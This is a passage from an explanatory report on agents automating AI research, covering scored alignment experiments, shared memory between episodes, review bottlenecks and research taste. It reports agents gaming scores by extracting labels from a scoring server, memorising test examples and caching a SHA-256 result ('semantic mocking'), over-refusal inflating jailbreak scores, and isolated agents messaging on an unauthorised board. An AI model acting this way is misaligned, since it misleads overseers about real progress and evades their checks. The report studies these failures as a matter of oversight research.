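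In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agents were optimising their Petri score, so the Petri audit was no longer a separate check.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

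Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, saw how each one did and kept the best, so they also benefited from lucky measurements. Being unable to revise was a particular disadvantage because an idea scored zero if it made even one benchmark slightly worse. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

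The deception figures in Anthropic's announcement, 85% for the agents and 20% for people, need the same caution. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas, good and bad.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. All the agents had read a survey of published research, so this shows only that starting from one more human idea didn't help, not that human ideas are useless.

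In the April experiment, by contrast, giving each agent a different vague direction helped a lot. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. The later experiment used a newer model, different problems and a literature survey, and any of these could explain the difference in results.

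### Who divided the work

In both experiments the agents planned their own research over several days, without being given a list of short jobs. During development, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which an agent had to propose an idea, plan, write code, run a quick test, train and analyse the results. This did worse than no workflow because it pushed agents into full training runs too early. Agents that were free to choose often ran a small experiment first to test an idea's main assumption.

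Wen and colleagues also preferred this freedom to evolutionary search, which may drop a good idea because one training run became unstable and scored badly. An agent can read the training logs, correct the faulty setting and rerun the training. They didn't confirm these observations at full scale. If the observations hold up, they count against having people divide a project into steps in advance, but an agent can still divide it into short jobs as it goes.

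Because each attempt received a score, people could stop these long projects at any time and keep the best method without having to trust an agent's account of the work. In the August experiment, every attempt also began in a new session, with a file of notes on earlier ones, so no single session had to last for the whole project. Other groups have run agents for longer. In *AutoRL* (2026), one run lasted 14.7 days and continued through 11 failures, although the agents were mainly good at tuning and repairing an existing training recipe.

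Neither experiment is reported to have trained Claude on how its research turned out, so agents can answer a scored question over several days without further long-horizon training. But the experiments don't show how Claude learned to plan research, and its earlier training may have included long tasks. Wen and colleagues also suggest using the agents' logs to train future agents. If developers rewarded every action in a log according to the final PGR, the feedback horizon would be five days.

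### What people still supplied

Anthropic says setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played" in the April experiment. That role took a lot of work. The researchers picked a problem with a single objective measure, found two models with a large enough gap between them, and built datasets that were hard to game. They also gave the agents their starting directions and looked for cheating afterwards. In August, people read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it.

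*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) distinguishes between carrying out a concrete objective, where an agent can check each step, and research with a vague objective and noisy results. Choosing training data is the second kind, because nobody can tell whether a choice is good before an expensive training run. In Anthropic's experiments, people spent much of their effort turning a vague question into a concrete one. Anthropic expects that evaluating results could replace generating ideas as the main bottleneck.

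### When the score and the aim diverge

Some agents in the April experiment raised their scores without learning anything about weak supervision. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and always chose that answer. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR went up. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours.

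The August experiment kept test examples away from the agents, and a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

It can also help to warn agents that they will be tested on held-out data as well as the scored examples. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two agents the same scored task using recordings of Quran recitation. One limited itself to general solutions even when this lowered its score, while the other memorised the examples used for scoring. After the researchers added a paragraph with this warning, the memorising stopped and the large difference in scores disappeared.

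Agents can also improve a score without getting closer to the aim, even when none of them cheats. Chen and colleagues had one team optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the material a model reads. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It also did well on a second benchmark, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a third and widened the gap by 12% on a fourth.

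With jailbreaks, the easiest way to improve the score was to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On one benchmark, methods that refused too much closed 80% of the gap, while acceptable methods closed 29%. Chen and colleagues had expected this and added a check for it. Without the check, the search would have selected a less useful model as an improvement in safety.

Beyond some point, raising the score may also stop improving behaviour. On deception, the untrained model got 7.5 in the Petri audit, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking got 5.4 and the winner got 5.7, so going from the middle of the ranking to the top doesn't seem to have reduced deception further. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, with 8.7 for the untrained model, 2.5 for the middle method and 2.1 for the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, too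 few to be sure that the improvement levels off.

For some questions, people can't tell whether the score still reflects the aim. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is common in alignment research. Nobody can safely give a dangerous system real power to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much the results mean. People can make systematic errors in these judgements.

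Dividing the work into scored questions doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to combine the answers. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make shared errors more common, since copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. They also warn that agents may eventually design the measures themselves, and a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that optimises for it.

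## Carrying memory from one job to the next

A model that starts each job afresh retains nothing from the previous one. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change between jobs, and its context window limits how much text it can read at once. A project made of short jobs can therefore make progress only if each job leaves something the model can read in later jobs. In Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures, this was a file of notes on earlier attempts. Larger projects need more than that file, and the notes, code, logs and scores that remain after a job make up the project's shared state.

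### What one episode leaves for the next

Most systems combine four kinds of record. A task list shows which jobs exist and which have passed their checks. A code repository keeps every saved version of the code, so a later episode can undo a bad change. An experiment log records the settings and result of each run, including failures, and a handoff note explains where the work stopped. AI Engineer (2026) describes a system in which the first episode takes a vague request, such as building a copy of the chat program Slack, and creates a feature list, a progress file, a repository, a start-up script and flags that record whether each feature passes its tests.

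Suppose a team uses files like these to speed up the five-minute training run from the earlier worked example. The first three episodes, of about an hour each, might go like this:

| Episode | Reads | Does | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rules, the timing script and the starting code | Runs the code eight times (300 seconds on average) and finds that one operation takes 60 of those seconds | A task list, a settings file, the eight times, and a note to start with the slow operation |
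| 2 | Everything from episode 1 | Tries lower precision, which misses the target loss, then writes a kernel that is 1.5 times as fast | The new kernel, a log entry for the failed idea, and the new time of 280 seconds |
| 3 | The files as episode 2 left them | Raises the learning rate and needs 5% fewer steps; one still higher setting crashes | New settings, the new time of 266 seconds, and a note that higher learning rates are unstable |

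The third episode starts from the faster version and doesn't waste time on lower precision, even though its model has no memory of the first two. But its last note is too strong, because only one run crashed. If the model in a fourth episode reads the note but not the log, it may never try a setting that would have worked.

An episode can also fill its own context window. The usual remedy is context compaction, in which a model continues from a summary of the earlier text. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now routinely do this well before the window is full. Anthropic distinguishes compaction from a context reset, which starts a new agent with an empty window and a structured handoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a problem that resets fixed but compaction did not.

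Compaction usually happens more than once, and each new summary replaces the previous summary and the text added since. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. A setting saved in a file that nobody rewrites stays exact, but the agent has to remember to read the file.

### Two large software projects

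Ryan Greenblatt built an orchestrator, a program that divides a project into jobs and assigns them to instances of a model, and tried it on two large pieces of software. Each run seemed to him to do 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program beat, or came close to beating, a large closed-source product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. He expected the other program to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Greenblatt didn't name the programs, so outsiders can't check his estimates.

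He spent an hour or two writing guidance at the start. Later he had to remind the system which measures mattered, tell it to keep going and get it to clean up its code. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice per day would help a lot, because the system's mistakes are often obvious to someone who knows little about the details but keeps the overall aim in mind.

The same setup achieved much less on an AI research task, which was to improve something already well optimised. Greenblatt thinks it made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It mostly made small adjustments. It was poor at finding ideas and deciding which ones deserved more time, and better notes would probably not have fixed that.

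*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a bigger project in more detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He wanted to convert its 535,496 lines of code from a language called Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. About 50 workflows did this in 11 days. Each workflow was a loop that assigned one kind of job, and up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was reporting on his own employer's model.

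Sumner first discussed the conversion with Claude for three hours, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide called PORTING.md. A workflow then determined how long Bun needs to keep each part of its data structures in memory and stored the results in a second file, LIFETIMES.tsv. After a trial on three files, Claude instances converted all 1,448 files.

None of the new code worked at first. The compiler's list of about 16,000 errors became the next task list. For each batch of errors, one instance wrote fixes, two others looked for mistakes in them, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning. Later task lists came from crashes and failing tests.

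The Rust version eventually passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests the new version is in wide use.

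Both Greenblatt's software projects and the Bun port had strong tests. Bun's suite makes more than a million checks, and it was written in a different language from Bun itself, so it worked equally well on the old and new versions. When the tests didn't settle a question, an instance could check what the Zig code did. Researchers rarely have an existing solution to compare with. The work was also easy to divide in Christiano's sense, since a newcomer could fix one error without understanding the rest. Even so, Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when he saw recurring mistakes.

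### How shared memory fails

Even the Bun port had trouble with shared files. Two minutes into the main conversion, instances working in the same repository began setting aside or discarding each other's unsaved changes. Sumner banned the commands that caused this and divided the instances among four copies of the repository.

One of the port's 19 known regressions came from a message to a later episode. An instance needed a number that depended on other code, so it wrote 64 as a placeholder and added a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. No later phase did, and the tests still passed. The placeholder reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

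Trehan and Chopra (2026) used much weaker checks in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They made four attempts to take machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper, using six agents that shared a repository of files. Three attempts failed, and memory problems were only part of the reason. As the files accumulated, the models lost track of earlier decisions, settings and completed work. The coding agent made up settings instead of looking them up in the plan, and it called functions from earlier in the project incorrectly. The paper was drafted from recent results without consulting the original idea, so it read like a list of experiments with no motivation.

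Trehan and Chopra added a settings file, mentioned it in every prompt, and had the agent write a log at the end of each session. This helped, but the logs kept growing until they became hard to manage. The models they used, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and newer ones may be better at keeping track of a project.

But more recent work finds that summaries still cause problems. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gave a model summarised and complete versions of the same history and sampled 24 possible next actions for each. The summaries distorted the model's decisions, though the experiment couldn't fully separate the effects of missing information from those of poor use of what remained. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent can't detect a summary's errors from the summary alone.

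*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) identifies a more specific fault. After compaction, an agent can't distinguish its own plans from facts it learned by running something. Most of the 29 compaction prompts in the paper's survey ask for decisions and next steps, so plans often end up in summaries. The paper proposes a judge model that compares each summary entry with the original outputs and removes entries that contain only plans or interpretations. The judge would probably keep the note about learning rates in the example above, because it came from a real crash.

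Memory failures can also be hard to recognise. *T1* (2026) reports a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of a faulty setting. Agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Training produced rewards as usual. A developer who saw only the longer runs might have penalised length, which would not have restored the missing memory.

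### Whether experience helps

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain from their own notes. They gave seven models research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours and scored the results from 0 to 1. In one experiment, they continued each run from about its midpoint in two ways. One agent kept its memory, while the other got only the current code, stripped of comments, without the notes or earlier context. On average over 32 tasks, memory raised the next version's score for six of the seven models, by 0.036 (Claude Opus 4.7) to 0.145 (LongCat-2.0).

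Lessons from one task were less reliable on another. Each model wrote a short file about a task it had finished, and new runs on 19 other tasks started with such a file. The average change in score ranged from a gain of 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a loss of 0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though a loss that small could be chance because each model made only three runs per task. DeepSeek's lessons emphasised checking constraints and undoing bad changes, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. But Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a lesson about storing results for reuse to a task whose inputs rarely repeated.

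Gemini also recorded a way of cheating, which it called "semantic mocking", as a general lesson. In a later task, it was supposed to speed up the calculation of a SHA-256 digest, a kind of fingerprint for data. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.620, but the calculation was no faster. A shared lesson can therefore spread reward hacking from one task to another without further training.

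More structured records might make such problems easier to trace. *JANUS* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) stores a project as a graph. Each node contains a proposed experiment, a forecast of its value and links to the earlier proposals it builds on. The code and the result are added later. A model makes the forecast before the experiment runs, so anyone can compare it with the result. The system uses these comparisons to write "skills", which are instructions for later rounds.

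On 30 machine-learning research tasks, JANUS scored 41.1 with DeepSeek-V4 Flash, compared with 38.9 for OpenAI's Codex agent using the same model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, JANUS scored 46.9 and Codex 44.8. These gains of about two points can't be attributed to the graph alone, because JANUS also compares and revises several proposals before choosing one. On three further tasks, results got worse when Liu and colleagues stopped the system from updating its skills.

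The forecasts cover more than the next experiment. Let b_t be the best score before round t. The reward for that round is the improvement b_(t+1) − b_t, and the forecast concerns the sum of all rewards until the budget runs out at round T:

(b_(t+1) − b_t) + (b_(t+2) − b_(t+1)) + … + (b_T − b_(T−1)) = b_T − b_t

The intermediate scores cancel, so the aim is to choose the experiment that will lead to the best final result. In practice, a model compares proposals on their likely immediate gain, how informative they would be, and what they would make possible later. A version that considered only immediate gain did worse on all three further tasks. JANUS therefore plans for the end of the project, even though it adapts by rewriting instructions rather than by training its models on the project's outcome.

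### Does shared memory restore a long horizon?

In an objection to Drexler, Rohin Shah argued that a model can still plan after its training has finished if it has an external memory. Systems like JANUS have such a memory, so short episodes don't prevent them from making long plans.

Even when notes carry over between jobs, training can still reward only short-term results. If the only reward is a checker's score for the kernel at the end of episode 2, a note written in that episode gets no reward for helping in episode 40. Training therefore doesn't encourage the model to write notes for the sake of distant results. The project's memory also stays in files that people can read and correct, like the programs in a search loop.

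In practice, people can't read everything. The instances that ported Bun produced 690 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 34,000 hours to read them. But Sumner did read the two guides that the instances worked from. People can supervise a project's memory this way only if the most important files stay short.

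Critics can reply that the process as a whole still pursues a goal for weeks, and that it tends to keep notes that raise later scores. Suppose one note in 100 describes a way to fool the checker, and episodes that use it score twice as high as the rest. If each round copies notes in proportion to the scores they led to, the odds of picking that note double every round. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 128 to 99 after seven rounds, so more than half of the notes describe the trick. This has much the same effect as outcome-based training, except that it changes the notes instead of the model.

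The separation between episodes can also fail. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated an incident at OpenAI for METR and found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Shared files extend the project and make each job's effects last longer, but they don't by themselves lengthen the feedback horizon. A developer who bases each episode's reward only on what happens in that episode therefore still removes the pressure towards deception that Cotra describes, but needs separate checks to stop a bad note from affecting later jobs.

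Developers also have a reason to let rewards cross between episodes, because a note's value becomes clear only when a later episode uses it. *CompactionRL* (2026) includes summary writing in the run it trains the model on. *RECAP* (2026) explains that a reward for the final result is only a noisy signal of whether a particular summary helped. If a run has ten compactions and one reward at the end, the feedback on the first summary depends on everything that happens in the ten stretches of work after it. The feedback horizon is therefore the entire run, even though the model works from at most one window of text at a time.

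It may be possible to reward good notes earlier. A judge could compare each entry with the logs, as in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, or a new instance could try to reproduce the latest result using only the notes.

### Keeping episodes separate

A team that wants the boundaries between episodes to mean something has to make several choices:

- What may an episode write? Fixed fields for settings, scores and links to the raw logs leave less room for false conclusions or hidden instructions than free text does. The checker should record whether a job passed, so that the model can't mark its own work.
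- Who reads it? An instance that writes a kernel needs the specification and the tests, but it may not need the project's history. Bun's reviewers couldn't be swayed by the author's reasoning because they never saw it. Restricting access too much has a cost, since an instance that can't read the log may repeat a failed experiment.
- When does someone erase it? A team could delete all notes at the end of a project and keep only the lessons that a person has approved. It would have to clean the code as well, because Li and colleagues found that some models leave their findings in comments. Erasing notes in the middle of a project would lose some of the gains they measured.
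- Does any reward cross episodes? Training should use each episode's own score. The rule also has to cover any later training on saved logs.

These boundaries take effort to maintain, and developers may drop them as models improve. In an early Anthropic system for writing whole applications, Sonnet 4.5 needed context resets to stay on task. Opus 4.5 could work in one continuous session with compaction, so Anthropic dropped the resets but still had the model build one feature at a time and checked each one. This version cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent working alone, but it produced a working game, while the single agent's game was broken. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the division into features and moved the check to the end of the run.

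## Scheduling dependent jobs and human review

Shared files let one job build on another, but a job that needs another's output has to wait for it. A company that runs a thousand AI agents at once would get a thousandfold gain only if all the jobs were independent and nobody had to approve the results.

### The longest chain

Suppose a team wants to find out whether a change that made a small language model train faster also works for a larger one. It could divide the project into nine jobs:

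| Job | Waits for | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A. Write the plan | Nothing | 1 |
| B. Write the code for the change | A | 3 |
| C. Prepare the training text | A | 4 |
| D. Write tests for the finished models | A | 2 |
| E. Do a short trial run | B and C | 1 |
| F. Train the larger model with the change | E | 24 |
| G. Train it without the change | E | 24 |
| H. Compare the two models | D, F and G | 2 |
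| I. Review the result | H | 1 |

A dependency graph of this project has a point for each job and an arrow from each job to the jobs that depend on it. The longest chain runs from the plan (A) to the training text (C), the trial run (E), one of the long runs (F or G), the comparison (H) and the review (I). It takes 1 + 4 + 1 + 24 + 2 + 1 = 33 hours.

One worker doing the jobs in turn would need 62 hours, so extra workers can make the project at most 1.9 times as fast. No more than three jobs can run at the same time, so any agents beyond three would be idle. Faster agents don't help much either. If AI did everything except the three runs ten times as fast, the project would still take 25.8 hours, because the trial run and the long runs take 25 hours by themselves. The team could shorten the runs by using more chips for each, which helps up to a point, or by training a smaller model, but then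 they would be answering a different question.

A thousand agents are more useful in a search loop, where each can test a different program. But AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices came from 15 successive changes. If each change built on the one before, the search needed at least 15 rounds, no matter how many programs it tested per round.

Anthropic applies a rule from computing, Amdahl's law, to this kind of limit. Let f be the share of the original time that AI can speed up, and s the number of times faster that share becomes. Then

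speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.8 and s = 10, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches a limit of 1/0.2 = 5. In the nine-job project, AI can speed up only 8 of the 33 hours on the longest chain, so the limit is about 1.3.

The formula assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before. If the other 20% is all human review, and AI-written code takes twice as long to review, the speed-up falls from 3.6 to about 2.1.

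### Mistakes along a chain

Long chains of jobs are also fragile. If one unnoticed mistake ruins the result, a project that needs n jobs in a row, each with probability p of being right, succeeds with probability p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 37%.

Checking each output before the next job starts makes the chain much more reliable. With a perfect checker and one retry, a job fails only if both attempts fail. Its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999, and the chain succeeds 99% of the time.

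Real checkers miss some mistakes. Suppose a checker catches a share c of the bad outputs and never rejects a good one, and the agent retries until something passes. The probability that an accepted output is right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

With c = 0.9, this is about 0.999, and the 100-job chain succeeds about 90% of the time. The retries add only about 1% to the number of attempts.

This calculation treats mistakes as independent, but an agent that misunderstands a vague instruction will probably misunderstand it again. It also treats checking as instant. If a person spends ten minutes on each of the 100 outputs, the checks add almost 17 hours to the chain, or about two working days.

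### Code that is quick to write and slow to review

Human review has already become a new bottleneck at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

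The eightfold and fourfold figures cover different groups and different kinds of output, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much work is delayed by review. By Amdahl's law, an eightfold speedup in coding alone would give a fourfold overall gain only if coding had previously taken up 86% of people's time. That seems too much for researchers, so AI probably sped up other work too, or the staff overestimated their gain.

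An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before anyone merges them. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful because its engineers had missed those bugs, but the proportion is low enough to be a reason not to rely on the reviewer alone.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which another person normally reviews) that each engineer merged. The monthly number per active developer rose from about 21 to 44 between early 2025 and April 2026.

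He and colleagues estimated the gain from AI at about 1.46 times, after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and other methods gave smaller estimates. The 1.46 figure is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, since the company had many new projects and set no limit on AI use.

Pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up partly by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, which fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share with written review comments fell from 39% to 21%.

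Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests of similar size.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 AI organisations and found that human review also tends to decline there as signs of AI automation increase. The human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use than for others, but this difference disappears when the results are weighted by contributor.

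*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular code repositories. People may still have checked some of them without leaving a comment.

### From code to finished software

Review is one of several steps between writing code and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, led to 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but only 50% more projects worked on and 30% more releases.

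Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have needed longer to find them.

They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. Let σ measure how easily that input can replace human effort. If σ is below 1, and AI makes the input unlimited while human effort stays fixed, the stage's output can grow by a factor of at most

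(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

With θ = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, this factor is 5, the same as Amdahl's ceiling for f = 0.8. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which would lower the ceiling to about 1.7 at the same θ. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, so the real ceiling is probably higher.

The study's 30% figure is a poor forecast for AI research because it covers software releases rather than research results and leaves out companies' internal software. The study does show that we may learn little about final output by counting commits or finished short jobs.

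### The person who decides what comes next

Agents also need human help while they work. Over six months in 2026, agents at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention may take only a minute, but an agent that gets stuck at midnight may have to wait until morning. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, so one person often had to keep several agents running.

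People still do most of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each human message led to about ten actions by Claude, or about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. A model classified the decisions. The study covered only sessions in which a person took part, so it leaves out the most automated work.

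AI researcher Daniel Paleka doubts that developers need to hand over this role soon. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, he prefers using AI to give human researchers faster feedback for now, because a big project contains a lot of "dark matter", which no list of jobs covers. Useful jobs include writing code from instructions, running experiments, looking for bugs and warning a researcher when something seems wrong.

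In the nine-job project, for example, an agent watching the long runs might notice after an hour that the training text is corrupted. The researcher could then restart the runs immediately instead of discovering the problem the next day.

Paleka thinks developers can train models for these jobs fairly easily, because they can generate many scored examples or record what their own researchers do. If he is right, tests of how well AI does research on its own are a poor guide to how much it speeds up a company. He offers no measurements, but OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

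### Whether the gains sustain themselves

Faster research produces better models, which could speed up research again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this loop could keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, it can if the following product is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms)

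They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to improving it both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last factor at 6.5. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

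Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff really had become four times as productive over that period, the gain would be about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. But they have almost no direct evidence on the middle factor, which they think is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't settle the question because companies were also adding staff and computing power.

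The same model suggests a limit for a programme of easily checked jobs. If training a model involves two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the total cost can't fall below the cost of the other. Some jobs also have limited room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already runs at half the chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress might speed up for a while and then stall on work that is hard to check.

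### The pressure to automate the orchestrator

Suppose agents do 80% of a project 100 times as fast as people did. By Amdahl's law, the whole project then goes 4.8 times as fast. Making the agents ten times faster raises this only to 5.0, but giving them half of the remaining human work instead raises it to 9.2. Once the short jobs are fast, a company therefore gains most by automating the work of the human orchestrator, who assigns jobs, reads results and decides what comes next.

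Training a model to direct research agents may be the cheapest option, since one model can run many projects at once and companies already have logs of how their researchers direct agents. The model could learn to imitate the researchers' decisions without any reward based on how projects turned out. But imitation alone would teach it little about which decisions were good.

Paleka expects companies to use reinforcement learning on the entire process, from idea to code to experiment to result, to learn which ideas are good. He notes that these results are sparse and arrive long after the idea. Training an orchestrator on them would be long-horizon training, even if every job it assigned took ten minutes.

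## Choosing what to investigate

Companies would have less reason to train an orchestrator on whole projects if they could divide its judgement into short jobs too. The most serious objection to decomposition is that this judgement can't be divided. On this view, research advances because somebody keeps a whole project in mind and repeatedly decides what is worth doing, which no single job includes. Richard Ngo's doubt about dividing the work of writing an essay was an early version of this objection. If this objection is right, a company could automate every job on its list and still need a person to choose the jobs.

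Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste. It means skill at choosing problems, experiments and interpretations before anyone knows the results.

### Four decisions

Suppose a team's language model is bad at answering questions about long documents. The team will have to make at least four kinds of decision, and a checker can see something different about each:

| Decision | Example | What a checker can see soon | What it can't see |
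|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Work on long documents, or on something else? | Whether somebody has already published an answer, and roughly what the work would cost | Whether the answer will matter, which may take years to become clear |
| Choosing the next experiment | Move the answer to different places in the document, or train on longer texts? | The cost, and whether the possible results would separate rival explanations | What the other experiment would have shown |
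| Reading an ambiguous result | Longer training texts raised the score by one point in one run. Is that real? | Whether the gain survives repeated runs, and whether the raw logs match the report | Which of several explanations is right, until someone runs another experiment |
| Abandoning a dead end | Three fixes have failed. Try a fourth? | Time and money spent since the last improvement | Whether the fourth would have worked |

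Short jobs are most useful for interpreting results, because repeating a run is a short job. They are less useful for choosing an experiment or deciding to give up on an approach, because a checker sees only the results of the option the team took. The team can try both options and compare them if runs take five minutes, but usually can't if they take a month.

### Agents on two unpublished papers

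*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tests everything in the table except the choice of problem. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't public yet, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

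They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether people could split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was about an alarm that warns, without access to the right answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, rented GPUs and web access.

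The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Engineering wasn't the reason, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU machines, and needed people only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

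The agents went wrong once they had some results. The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five. The alarm agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then concluded that the model's internal signals couldn't support a better alarm, and spent the remaining days on a paper about that negative result. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

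A little arithmetic shows why a small experiment is a poor reason to drop an idea. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being right, and a small test would detect a right idea only 30% of the time and wrongly support a bad one 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right is still

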